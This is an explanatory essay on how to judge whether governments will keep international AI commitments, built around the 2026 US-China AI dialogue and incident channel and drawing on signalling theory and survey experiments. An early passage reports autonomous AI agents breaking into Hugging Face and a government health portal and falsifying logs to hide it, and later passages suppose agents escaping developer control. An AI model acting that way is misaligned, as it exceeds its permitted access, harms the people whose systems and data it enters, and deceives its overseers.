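# Judging Whether Governments Will Keep International AI Commitments: Joint Statements, Named Contacts, Exercises and Verification

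## What is being judged, and the US-China arrangement of 2026

An international AI commitment is a government's stated promise to one or more other governments about what it will or won't do with artificial intelligence. Some commitments require little more than a meeting, while others concern how armed forces use weapons. In late September 2026 the United States and China, whose companies build the world's most powerful AI models, announced two fairly modest commitments. They would hold a government dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up an incident channel, an agreed line for telling each other about serious AI incidents.

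Recent events explain the interest in such a line. In July 2026 nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The US-funded broadcaster Voice of America recounted both episodes in *US, China plan AI incident channel*. If the next break-in hit a Chinese hospital, officials in Beijing would have to decide quickly whether it was an accident or an attack, and it is unclear how Washington would reassure them. AFP quoted the researcher Christopher LaRoche raising that problem in its preview of the November talks, The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

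A legislator, a journalist or an official in a third country who is deciding what to believe about the September announcement can draw only on two short government statements, some remarks to reporters, and whatever the two governments have done since.

### Credibility, compliance, verification and effectiveness

That question involves four separate concepts. Credibility is how likely a government is, on the available evidence, to keep its commitment. Compliance is conduct that matches the commitment, whether or not outsiders know about it. Verification is gathering and assessing evidence about whether a party is complying. Effectiveness is how much the commitment, if kept, would reduce the danger that prompted it.

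People slide between these all the time, and it is easy to construct cases where they come apart:

- **A credible promise with no effect.** Two governments promise that their leading AI companies will test new models before release, and the companies already do. The promise is about as credible as promises get, because it asks for nothing new, and for the same reason it makes nobody safer.
- **Compliance from a government that nobody should trust.** A government promises to report any AI agent that escapes its developer's control and crosses the border. For two years no agent escapes. The government has complied perfectly by sending no messages, and outsiders know no more about what it would do in a real case than they knew on the first day.
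- **Compliance that nobody can verify.** Two governments promise that a human will take part in every major military decision that involves AI. Both armed forces may be keeping the promise to the letter. An outsider who cannot see inside their command systems has no way to tell.
- **Good verification of a doubtful promise.** A government promises to build no more giant data centres in a named province. Satellite photographs would expose a breach within months. But a government that wants the computing power badly enough may build in plain view.

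Some apparent disagreements about the US-China channel disappear when the questions are separated. In The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, called the September talks a success because both sides had committed to keep talking. In the same article, Manoj Harjani, a research fellow at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, doubted whether the two governments would use an alert system effectively, and expected little change in the competition between them. Both could be right, because Chen was talking about whether the dialogue will continue and Harjani mostly about whether it will help.

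### Political and legally binding commitments

Governments can make legally binding commitments or political ones. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states governed by international law. A political commitment is an undertaking between governments that is not binding in international law. To tell them apart, lawyers ask whether the parties meant to create legal obligations. The document's title doesn't settle this, so a "memorandum" can be binding and a "declaration" may not be.

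Breaking a treaty gives the other party a legal claim and, if the breach is serious enough, the right to suspend its own obligations. When a state breaks a political commitment, the other party can complain, retaliate and trust it less next time. The legal difference is limited, because no police force enforces treaties and many let a party withdraw on notice. The approval process may matter more. A treaty often needs a legislature's approval (in the United States, two thirds of the senators present, although presidents also conclude binding executive agreements without that vote). Getting that approval takes political effort and makes the promise harder for the next government to drop. Governments can make and revise political commitments quickly, which suits a technology that changes every few months, but they can also abandon them just as quickly.

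On the public evidence, the September arrangement is a political commitment, which each government announced in its own statement. In press accounts of those statements, the only document the two sides agreed to sign is a memorandum of understanding on military crisis communications, a related subject. Using a political commitment is not a sign of bad faith. It may be only a small disadvantage for an incident channel, because each government wants the other's warnings and either can stop sending its own if the other does.

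### How a sincere government can still fail

Credibility is partly a matter of honesty, but a government can mean every word and still not deliver.

A government may lack the capacity to keep its commitment. It can pass on only the warnings it receives, and AI companies see most incidents first. Paul Triolo, a China and technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Washington and Beijing would each first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and probably hire technical staff. American arrangements are at an early stage. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that companies which had signed its AI accord, among them OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, would form internal teams and hire external auditors to monitor model safety by the end of the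 year, with minimum internal standards to follow by 31 January 2027. These steps, described in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), concern the companies' monitoring of themselves, and a duty to report incidents to the government would be a further step.

Leaders also change, and the 2026 dialogue is the second the two countries have attempted. In May 2024, Biden administration officials met Chinese counterparts in Geneva for what both governments treated as the opening of an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) names the chairs as Yang Tao, a director-general at the Chinese foreign ministry, and, for the United States, Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council. Later that year, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden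 agreed that humans must control the decision to fire nuclear weapons. AFP observed in The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance* that little further cooperation followed. When the two governments resumed the dialogue in 2026, the United States had a new president, and both sides worked through economic officials instead of diplomats.

Incentives can shift even while the same people remain in office. Under a 1998 agreement, the American and Chinese armed forces meet to reduce the risk of accidents at sea and in the air. The meetings stopped in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree 2027 maritime working group agenda*. Ships and aircraft were no less likely to collide during those twenty months, but being seen to talk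 had become more politically damaging.

### From Beijing in May to Washington in September

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in mid-May 2026, but accounts of the result differ. The Standard quoted a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, as saying on 19 May that the two leaders had "agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence". The Straits Times later wrote that they had discussed the idea without formalising it. Both accounts can be true if the leaders agreed to a dialogue in principle but left its form and date open. That would fit the four months that passed before anything visible happened.

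On 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the two countries now had an AI dialogue, that its next meeting might be in about two months, and that the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. He did not explain how the system would work. Four days later a spokesman for China's commerce ministry confirmed that the two sides had held their "first dialogue on AI" within their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

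The leaders' summit in Washington followed that week. The White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), shortly before midnight on Friday 25 September, Washington time. The Chinese foreign ministry released its readout, a government's own account of a meeting, on Saturday 26 September. The two texts describe the AI outcomes in similar terms: a dialogue, a channel for incidents, and another exchange in or by November. The American text calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. The Chinese text was one page long and "light on details", according to the Associated Press report that ABC News published as *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the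 American side also left unclear which incidents would justify using the channel.

The US and China held a first AI dialogue in Geneva in 2024, but the Chinese commerce ministry also called the September 2026 meeting in New York the first, and Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* described the November session as the inaugural one. Anyone who judges the relationship by its launches will overrate it. A second or third meeting of the same body, with the same officials, would be better evidence that the dialogue has become established.

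### The weeks before the November deadline

For a while there was little public evidence of the preparations. He Lifeng spoke by video with Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, on 6 November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026), covers trade and Chinese complaints about new American restrictions but does not mention AI.

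Bessent gave the fullest American description of the plan on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He repeated that they had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries, as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

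Six days later the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls on advanced AI chips. The new rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies headquartered in the United States. It is meant to stop Chinese firms from using American chips through data centres in third countries. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures on 17 November. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

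The rule broke neither of the September promises. The United States had not undertaken to sell chips, and Xi still gave Trump a rare airport welcome. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to Bloomberg's report in Mint, *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The department that leads the AI dialogue with Beijing therefore also helped write the latest restrictions on Beijing's access to AI chips. Bessent had also complained in public about delays at the Commerce Department in restricting some exports. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that the Chinese see an internal fight in the United States and "don't really know who they can talk to". She also thought that Trump had less room to deliver on his promises after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. Changed incentives of this kind halted the maritime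 meetings in 2022, although nothing in the AI arrangement has halted yet.

The Shenzhen meeting of 19 November lasted about an hour. The Chinese readout called for more coordination on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, and left out the chip dispute. By then the two governments had agreed "in principle to explore" a notification mechanism, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, but its scope and operation remained unclear. In September both governments had announced a stronger agreement, to establish a channel, but no public evidence shows one in operation. Trump warmly told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but a political commitment between two presidents is weak because it depends on both of them staying in power.

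Trump and Bessent each made a further spoken claim on 20 November. Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but did not say what they would be or when they would be negotiated, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). A day earlier he had told the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Bessent said in a television interview that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same sentence he spoke of "major military actions", a much narrower class. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement released after the talks contains this agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's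 *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

### Whether the November exchange took place

The only promise with a deadline was to hold another AI exchange by the end of November. Only the Taiwanese news site United Daily News (聯合新聞網) gives a precise date. Its article *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both sides had confirmed a session for 27 November and were preparing it under their trade consultations. On 24 November, a caption in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in the Chinese business publication Caixin, still described the exchange as due that month.

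A search of English and Chinese coverage up to 3 December 2026 could not establish whether the session took place. It found no report of the session, no list of attendees, and no readout or joint statement. The search was incomplete, so this is weak evidence that the session did not happen. It is weaker still because the governments can take days to comment. Bessent spoke about the September session on the day, but China's commerce ministry took four days. The two militaries held crisis communication talks in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and a Chinese defence ministry spokesman was describing them on 13 November, as Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) records. Given those delays, six days of silence after 27 November would be unremarkable, though six weeks would be stronger evidence that the session did not take place.

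Even a clear record might leave room for argument about compliance, because the September statements, as the press reported them, do not define it. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, and the leaders did discuss AI there. An American official could claim that the two sides met their deadline on 19 November. A critic could answer that the presidents spoke for an hour, much of it on other subjects, and that this was not an exchange between people who know how to test a model.

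The parallel military promise is better documented and offers a rough comparison. The two armed forces held their crisis talks at the start of November and a maritime safety meeting in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, both on schedule and with public dates. But the governments had also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on preventing military accidents, and it was still unfinished in November. Progress had been slow amid differing views within the US administration, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in December, at the summit of the G20 group of large economies.

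## When an observable act reveals intention: theory and experiments

By early December 2026, the American and Chinese governments had said a good deal about cooperating on AI but had done little that outsiders could see. An act, including a public statement, reveals a government's intention only to the extent that a government with different intentions would have been less likely to do it. If a government would announce a commitment whether or not it meant to keep it, the announcement doesn't help outsiders judge whether it will.

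### When cheap talk informs

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker can make without penalty, whether or not it is true. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides *Cheap Talk* describe two extreme cases. When speaker and listener want the same outcome, the speaker can reveal everything it knows and the listener can safely believe it. When one side's gain is the other's loss, the listener can treat the statement as meaningless.

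Some messages on an incident channel would be much easier to believe than others. A government gains nothing by giving a rival the wrong number for the office that answers the telephone at night, so the rival can believe the number. The rival has less reason to believe a claim that a break-in was an accident, because a government that had ordered the break-in would say the same thing.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows some quantity and sends a free message about it to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the sender in effect reports only the range in which the quantity lies. Communication becomes more informative as the two sides' preferences become more similar. Kono and Kandori's *Corrigendum* (2021) corrects incorrect statements in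 the original proof, and the theorem still holds.

A simple version of the model, with invented numbers, can describe an incident channel. Government A knows how severe an incident is on a scale from 0 to 100. Government B doesn't know, thinks every value equally likely, and wants its response to match the severity. A always wants the response to be ten points milder. If B took A's figures at face value, A would understate each one by ten points. B would learn to add the ten points back, A would understate by more, and soon B could no longer learn the severity from exact figures.

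A coarse report can still be credible. Suppose A says only "minor" or "serious", and both sides understand the line to fall at 70. B responds to each word with the middle of its range, which is 35 for "minor" and 85 for "serious". At a severity of exactly 70, A would like a response of 60, which is 25 points from both 35 and 85, so A doesn't care which word it uses. Below 70 it prefers the response to "minor", and above 70 the response to "serious", so A uses the right word out of self-interest.

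When preferences differ by ten points, the channel can sustain at most two words. At two points it can sustain five, and at 25 or more A's messages convey nothing. So rivals who distrust each other can still exchange useful warnings, as long as neither wants an overreaction, but they shouldn't expect fine detail.

Cheap talk is much less useful for judging whether a government will keep its promises. A government that plans to break a promise wants to be believed at least as much as a sincere one does. To tell the two apart, an outsider needs evidence that an insincere government would find harder to produce than a sincere one would.

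### Sinking costs and tying hands

The usual answer in international relations is a costly signal, an act that a government would find too burdensome or risky to perform if it lacked the intention it claims. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways of sending one. A government sinks costs when it spends money it cannot recover whatever it does later, as in Fearon's example of mobilising troops. It ties its hands when it exposes itself to later punishment for breaking its word, typically by voters at home.

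Sunk costs are useful only for what they reveal about a government willing to incur them, because they don't change its later incentives. Tied hands do change those incentives. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with separating signalling from commitment, two ideas that scholars had often confused.

Call a government firm if it will keep its commitment and unfirm if it will not. A sunk cost shows which kind a government is only if a firm government would accept it and an unfirm one would not. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the other side's trust is worth 50 to a firm government and 20 to an unfirm one. If a step costs 30, only the firm government will take it, so the step is informative. If it costs 10, both will take it, and if it costs 60, neither will. With tied hands, the test is whether the later penalty exceeds what the government would gain by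 breaking its word.

In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either signal. But Slantchev (2005) pointed out in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* that mobilisation sinks costs and ties hands at once, since the army must be paid for whether or not it fights and becomes more likely to win if it does. In a model with both effects, leaders can bluff. A costly act therefore makes a bluff less likely but doesn't rule it out.

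### Reassuring a government that expects the worst

Much of this work concerns threats, where a government wants its rival to believe it will fight. AI cooperation depends mostly on reassurance, where each government wants the other to believe it will share a warning, or hold back a capability, even when it could gain by doing otherwise.

The political scientist Andrew Kydd studied that problem in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). Two states may both prefer cooperation to exploiting each other and still fail to cooperate, because neither knows this about the other. One of them can break the deadlock with a gesture that would hurt it if the other proved hostile. The gesture must be risky enough that a state bent on exploitation wouldn't make it, but small enough that a trustworthy state could survive misjudging its rival. The unilateral Soviet troop cuts that Mikhail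 Gorbachev announced in December 1988 are a good example, because a government planning to attack western Europe would have wanted those troops.

A comparable gesture in AI might be a full technical account of how an agent escaped a company's control. It would help the rival protect its own systems but also give it a list of weaknesses. Such a gesture has disadvantages even for an honest government, unlike tying its hands, which has none as long as the government keeps its word. An honest government may therefore decide that a gesture is too dangerous, so refusing to make one is not proof of bad faith.

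Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider the harder problem of how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. In the example above, trust was worth more to the firm government. They argue that here it may be worth more to the aggressive one, which needs its rivals to stay calm until it has an overwhelming advantage. If trust is worth 50 to a restrained government and 80 to an aggressive one, the aggressive government will accept any sunk cost that the restrained one would, so no sunk cost can show rivals which kind of government they face.

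Tying hands is also difficult in that setting because the penalty must exceed the gains from domination, and a country that has achieved domination can ignore most of what other countries might do to it. Intentions can also change, because officials leave office and power may alter the people who hold it. Patell and Guest argue that reassurance may still work. A rival that doubts whether such an advantage is possible, or whether Washington would abuse it, needs less convincing, and several imperfect measures together may be enough.

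They chose an extreme case. A government that ignores an AI incident channel gains some secrecy and avoids some embarrassment, but it doesn't gain domination, so a much smaller penalty could make its promise to use the channel credible. Their argument applies more strongly to promises to slow down or give up a military capability, where a government that cheats gains an advantage precisely because the other side complied.

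### Four kinds of cost

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two signals, sunk costs and tied hands, differ both in when the government bears the cost and in whether the cost depends on what it does later. Combining these differences gives two more signals, installment costs and reducible costs. A government bears installment costs over time whatever it does, while it bears reducible costs at the start and recovers some or all of them if it keeps its word.

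One act can involve several of these costs. If the United States builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend an ally, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an installment cost. Upkeep is weaker evidence when a later government can stop paying. Quek illustrates reducible costs with the Cuban missile crisis. President Kennedy moved military families out of the Guantánamo base, which did little to improve the American chance of victory but would have made a war less costly. Soviet intelligence also reported that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties, and Khrushchev received that report shortly before he wrote to propose a peaceful settlement.

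Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the four categories to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They count public pledges to test models as tied hands and investment in testing facilities as a sunk cost. Systems that keep track of AI chips in data centres impose installment costs. Spending to make models more interpretable, so that people can see how the models reach their outputs, is a reducible cost.

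Some of these are weaker signals than their labels suggest. The report also lists licensing rules as sunk costs, but companies bear much of that expense, and the government may want the rules for domestic reasons. A testing facility is useful even to a country that doesn't intend to cooperate with anyone. It is stronger evidence about foreign policy if the government builds it to a specification that only a joint programme would need. A pledge ties a government's hands only if somebody will notice a breach and penalise the government for it. CSET itself warns that a signal can reach the wrong audience or carry an unintended meaning, and that companies may see its costs differently from governments.

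Quek tested the four mechanisms with 1,707 American adults recruited in December 2017 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Everyone read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Quek randomly assigned each person to one mechanism and to a signal that cost 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. People in the sunk-cost group, for instance, read that X had incurred the cost and couldn't recover it. Everyone then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

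| Kind of cost | When the government pays | CSET's example for AI | Average rating in Quek's experiments at cost 0, 2 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Testing facilities | 3.42, 2.99, 4.27 |
| Tied hands | Later, if it breaks its word | Public pledges to test models | 4.45, 4.18, 4.91 |
| Installment | Over time, whatever it does | Accounting for chips in data centres | 4.00, 3.85, 4.35 |
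| Reducible | Now, with some or all of it back if it keeps its word | More interpretable models | 3.11, 4.04, 4.95 |

Small costs did not raise credibility except when they were reducible. For the other three mechanisms, the average rating was slightly lower at a cost of 2 than at 0, though each difference could be due to chance. People may take a small signal as a sign that the sender would not pay for a bigger one. Compared with a free signal, an expensive one raised the rating by 0.85 points for sunk costs, 0.46 for tied hands and 1.84 for reducible costs. For installment costs the increase was 0.35 points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.147), although Quek writes in the abstract that every mechanism improves credibility when costs are high.

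The ratings don't support a ranking of the mechanisms, and comparisons within each row are safer. A cost of zero should mean the same thing in all four experiments, but the average ratings at zero range from 3.11 to 4.45. The wording of the tied-hands question apparently made the threat sound more credible even when X had nothing to lose. In addition, participants in the reducible-cost experiment read about a full refund, which few real projects offer.

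Quek tested threats by anonymous countries, whereas AI agreements consist of promises between governments with long histories. His participants were not diplomats, although he cites earlier work in which a group of elites responded much as the public did. Receivers can also ignore good evidence. In signalling games that Quek ran for a 2016 paper, players with strong resolve were more likely to pay for a signal, but the players who received one gave way no more often than those who received none.

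For an incident channel, the reducible-cost result supports investing in equipment and staff that are worth having only if the channel works, such as a secure line with bilingual technical experts on call. These cost money up front, and most of the return comes from using them.

### Would anyone punish a broken promise?

Tied hands depend on audience costs, the public support a leader loses by making a threat or promise and then failing to carry it out. These costs are hard to observe directly because a leader who breaks a promise usually also adopts a policy that some people dislike, and opinion polls don't separate the two reactions.

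Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, used survey experiments to separate disapproval of a broken threat from disapproval of the policy itself. Some respondents read about a president who stayed out of a foreign conflict. Others read about a president who threatened to intervene and then stayed out. The final policy was the same, so any extra disapproval in the second group was a reaction to the president's failure to carry out the threat. Tomz found such disapproval across a wide range of conditions, and it was greater when the president had escalated further before backing down.

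Tomz showed that the penalty exists, but not that it is big enough to change a leader's mind. Trager and Vavreck (2011) observed in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* that Tomz had not compared it with the support a leader would lose by going to war. They ran two large survey experiments that measured presidential approval after every possible outcome of a crisis, including war. AI promises need the same comparison. An American president who kept a promise to warn Beijing about a flaw in an American model might lose more support than one who quietly let the promise lapse.

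*Is There a Trump Effect?* describes an experiment from the 2016 presidential transition, before Donald Trump's first term, in which Republicans and Democrats punished him equally for empty threats, so partisan loyalty did not protect him from the penalty. The scenario again involved threats, and the evidence on broken promises of restraint is mixed. Levy and colleagues (2015) found that Americans disapproved of a president who promised to stay out of a conflict and then joined it, but Takei and Paolino (2023) did not find the effect when they repeated the experiment. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the United States appeared to gain.

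Potter and Baum (2010), in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication*, argue that audience costs depend on a free press, because people otherwise have no reliable way to learn whether a foreign policy succeeded. This suggests that Chinese promises are less credible than American ones, though Quek cites research that finds audience costs under authoritarian governments too. A confidential incident channel would also narrow the difference by weakening American audience costs. If Washington left a Chinese warning unanswered on a classified line, American voters would know no more about it than Chinese citizens until somebody leaked it.

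### The objection from historical crises

In survey experiments on audience costs, respondents react to a paragraph about an invented president. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, instead looked for these costs in the histories of crises since 1945, including Suez, the Cuban missile crisis and the Iran hostage crisis. They found hardly any and concluded that the costs are real but minor.

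Their explanation begins with the observation that leaders rarely make specific threats. They warn of "grave consequences" without saying what those would be, when they would follow, or what would trigger them. A leader who wants to back out can then argue that the opponent did something slightly different, that the opponent made up for its action elsewhere, or that some minor measure counts as carrying out the threat. A promise to report "serious" AI incidents is similarly vague, since a government that kept quiet could say that the incident was not serious enough.

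The public seems to care more about whether a policy is good than about whether it matches an earlier speech. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that opposed the use of force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat to use it. Concern for national honour doesn't depend on an explicit threat, so backing down can hurt a leader who never made one. Authoritarian governments threatened by democracies often failed to see the pressure that was supposed to make the threats believable.

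Defenders of the theory reply that historians should not expect to find many punished leaders, because leaders who fear punishment avoid threats they might have to abandon. The cost can then influence their behavior without appearing in the record. Records of whether governments keep their agreements have a similar problem, since governments choose which agreements to join. The political scientist Kenneth Schultz, who pressed the point about threats, suggested looking at how leaders reasoned during a crisis. Snyder and Borghard did so and still found little sign that fear of a domestic penalty had driven decisions. They agree that leaders avoid reckless bluffs, but think this is mainly because such bluffs are bad policy.

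More recent evidence answers part of the objection about foreign perceptions. In *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, Takei, Moon and Imada (2026) surveyed 1,404 people in the United States and cast them as citizens of the country under threat. Respondents correctly expected the threatening country's public to punish a leader who backed down, and the severity of the punishment they expected didn't depend on whether that country was a democracy. Ordinary Americans evidently understand the logic of audience costs, but the historical cases are still more direct evidence of whether officials in Beijing apply it when they interpret American politics.

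The experiments and the histories are compatible. People dislike inconsistency when a researcher isolates it, but in real politics many other considerations outweigh it. A public AI pledge therefore deserves some weight as a way for a government to tie its hands, and more if the pledge is specific and its audience wants the policy. A vague pledge to a rival on a subject few voters follow deserves very little weight.

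### Updating a belief step by step

Several modest pieces of evidence can together support a confident judgment. An imaginary population of 1,000 firm governments and 1,000 unfirm ones makes the arithmetic easy. A government picked at random from it has an even chance of being firm. Every percentage in this example is invented, and nobody has measured such rates for AI commitments.

Suppose that 90 per cent of firm governments and 70 per cent of unfirm ones issue a statement promising an incident channel. Among governments that have issued one, 80 per cent of the firm and 40 per cent of the unfirm name contacts. Among those that have done both, 60 per cent of the firm and 10 per cent of the unfirm hold an exercise. An observer who learns that a government has taken a step can discard the governments that didn't take it and count the rest.

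| What the observer knows | Firm governments left | Unfirm governments left | Chance that the government is firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| It issued a statement | 900 | 700 | 56% |
| It also named contacts | 720 | 280 | 72% |
| It also held an exercise | 432 | 28 | 94% |
| It named contacts but held no exercise | 288 | 252 | 53% |

Each step multiplies the odds that a government is firm by the probability that a firm government would take the step, divided by the probability that an unfirm one would. This ratio is about 1.3 for the statement, 2 for the contacts and 6 for the exercise. Nearly every firm government issues a statement, but so do most unfirm ones, so the statement hardly changes the estimate. The exercise changes it a lot, even though 40 per cent of the firm governments that have named contacts never hold one.

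The 10 per cent for exercises is the most doubtful figure. Once a government has appointed contacts, rehearsing with them may take little extra effort, and a government that names contacts for show may rehearse for show as well. Suppose that 30 per cent of the unfirm governments that have named contacts also hold exercises. Then 84 of them remain instead of 28, and the final estimate is 84 per cent instead of 94. An observer who used 10 per cent, perhaps because it is the rate among all unfirm governments, would be counting the same information twice, since naming contacts had already shown that this government was the sort that takes visible steps.

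People most often make this mistake when a statement is repeated. Suppose a minister makes a promise in a speech, repeats it on television, and then puts it in a press release. Someone who treats these as three independent statements, and applies the ratio for a statement to each, will raise their estimate from 50 to 68 per cent. But if any minister who made the speech would also have done the other two, the estimate should rise only to 56 per cent, as it would after the speech alone. Three newspapers quoting the same official also count as one piece of evidence.

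The bottom row of the table shows the effect of a missing step. With the original figure of 10 per cent, learning that a government has held no exercise lowers the estimate from 72 to 53 per cent, because 40 per cent of firm governments with contacts hold none, compared with 90 per cent of unfirm ones. This more than cancels what the contacts had added. A missing statement would lower the estimate more, from 50 to 25 per cent, because only 100 firm governments stay silent at the start, compared with 300 unfirm ones. Silence is therefore fairly strong evidence against firmness, even though a statement is only weak evidence for it.

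The absence of an exercise is meaningful evidence only if a firm government would probably have held one by now. Exercises take time to plan, so few governments would hold one within ten weeks. If 5 per cent of firm governments and 1 per cent of unfirm ones with contacts would do so, the absence of an exercise by then lowers the estimated probability that a government is firm from 72 to 71 per cent. Its absence after two years would be much stronger evidence.

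### Steps that only the other government can see

A missing exercise is also weaker evidence if the governments might have held one in secret. They could have kept it secret because it might expose how slowly an agency reacts or which AI systems it cannot defend, or because critics at home might attack any cooperation with a rival. CSET lists the tension between transparency, privacy and security as one of the trade-offs of costly signalling.

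Secrecy weakens some signals more than others. Private assurances are a standard case of cheap talk, as Patell and Guest note, and without an audience there can be no audience costs. But a government that secretly gives something up still loses it, and its rival may be able to check. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Kennedy administration privately told Moscow that it would remove American Jupiter missiles from Turkey. It removed them the following spring, which gave Soviet leaders evidence that it had kept its promise, even though it hid the bargain from the public for years.

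In the worked example, suppose that governments announce only half of their exercises. Hearing of no exercise then lowers the outsider's estimate from 72 to 65 per cent, rather than to 53. If they announce none, the outsider's estimate stays at 72, while a rival that started from the same figures and took part in the exercise has reached 94.

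## What a published joint statement shows

A joint statement is a single text that all the governments concerned have agreed and published. Anyone can read it, whereas few people will ever hear about a secret exercise. The statement proves that each government accepted its wording in public. None can easily deny that wording later, and officials can quote it to colleagues who would rather do nothing.

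A published joint statement doesn't prove that the governments mean the same thing by it. In the English version of the 1979 communiqué establishing diplomatic relations between the United States and China, the United States "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China. The Chinese version used 承认, which can also mean "recognises". American officials had to tell the Senate that they regarded the English text as the binding one.

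The September 2026 summit produced a milder case. Both governments published a promise to build their relationship on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, then said that fairness includes "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", as the Los Angeles Times' *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability* records. On 26 September Trump told reporters that the United States led China in AI by at least a year and would "keep it that way", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. If both governments shared Wang's definition, Trump rejected the agreement almost as soon as he had made it. More likely, they agreed on the three words without agreeing on what they meant.

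### From a spoken claim to a signed text

Agreements reach the public in several forms. The table below ranks them by how hard it would be for a government to deny later that it had agreed.

| Form | What outsiders learn | US-China example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken claim by one side | One official says there is an agreement | Bessent's account of an agreement on military AI, November 2026 |
| Separate readouts | Each government's own version, which may conflict with the other | The name "super intelligence", which only Washington lists as agreed, September 2026 |
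| Matching readouts | Both governments published the same undertaking | The AI dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 |
| Joint statement | Both governments accepted every word | The Geneva statement on trade, May 2025 |
| Signed text with annexes | Both governments accepted detailed procedures | The 2014 memorandum on encounters between ships and aircraft |

The September texts achieve nearly as much as separate statements can. The American sentences on AI and the wartime alliance, as reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), match those in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) almost word for word. Two press offices working separately were unlikely to produce such similar wording, so officials had very probably negotiated it.

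The two governments' accounts still differ on Iran. The White House wrote that Iran "can never have a nuclear weapon", while Beijing wrote that Iran should honour its commitment not to develop one. Apparently, each government published its own wording where it couldn't accept the other's.

Readers need the official texts for this sort of comparison. Xinhua published a summary, *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), three hours before it published the full list in English. The summary refers to a promised channel for "AI-related incidents", while the full list has "AI incidents". The summary's phrase is arguably broader, since it could include a fraud in which a criminal used a chatbot to write the emails. But the phrase probably came from a hurried translator, so it is weak evidence about Chinese policy.

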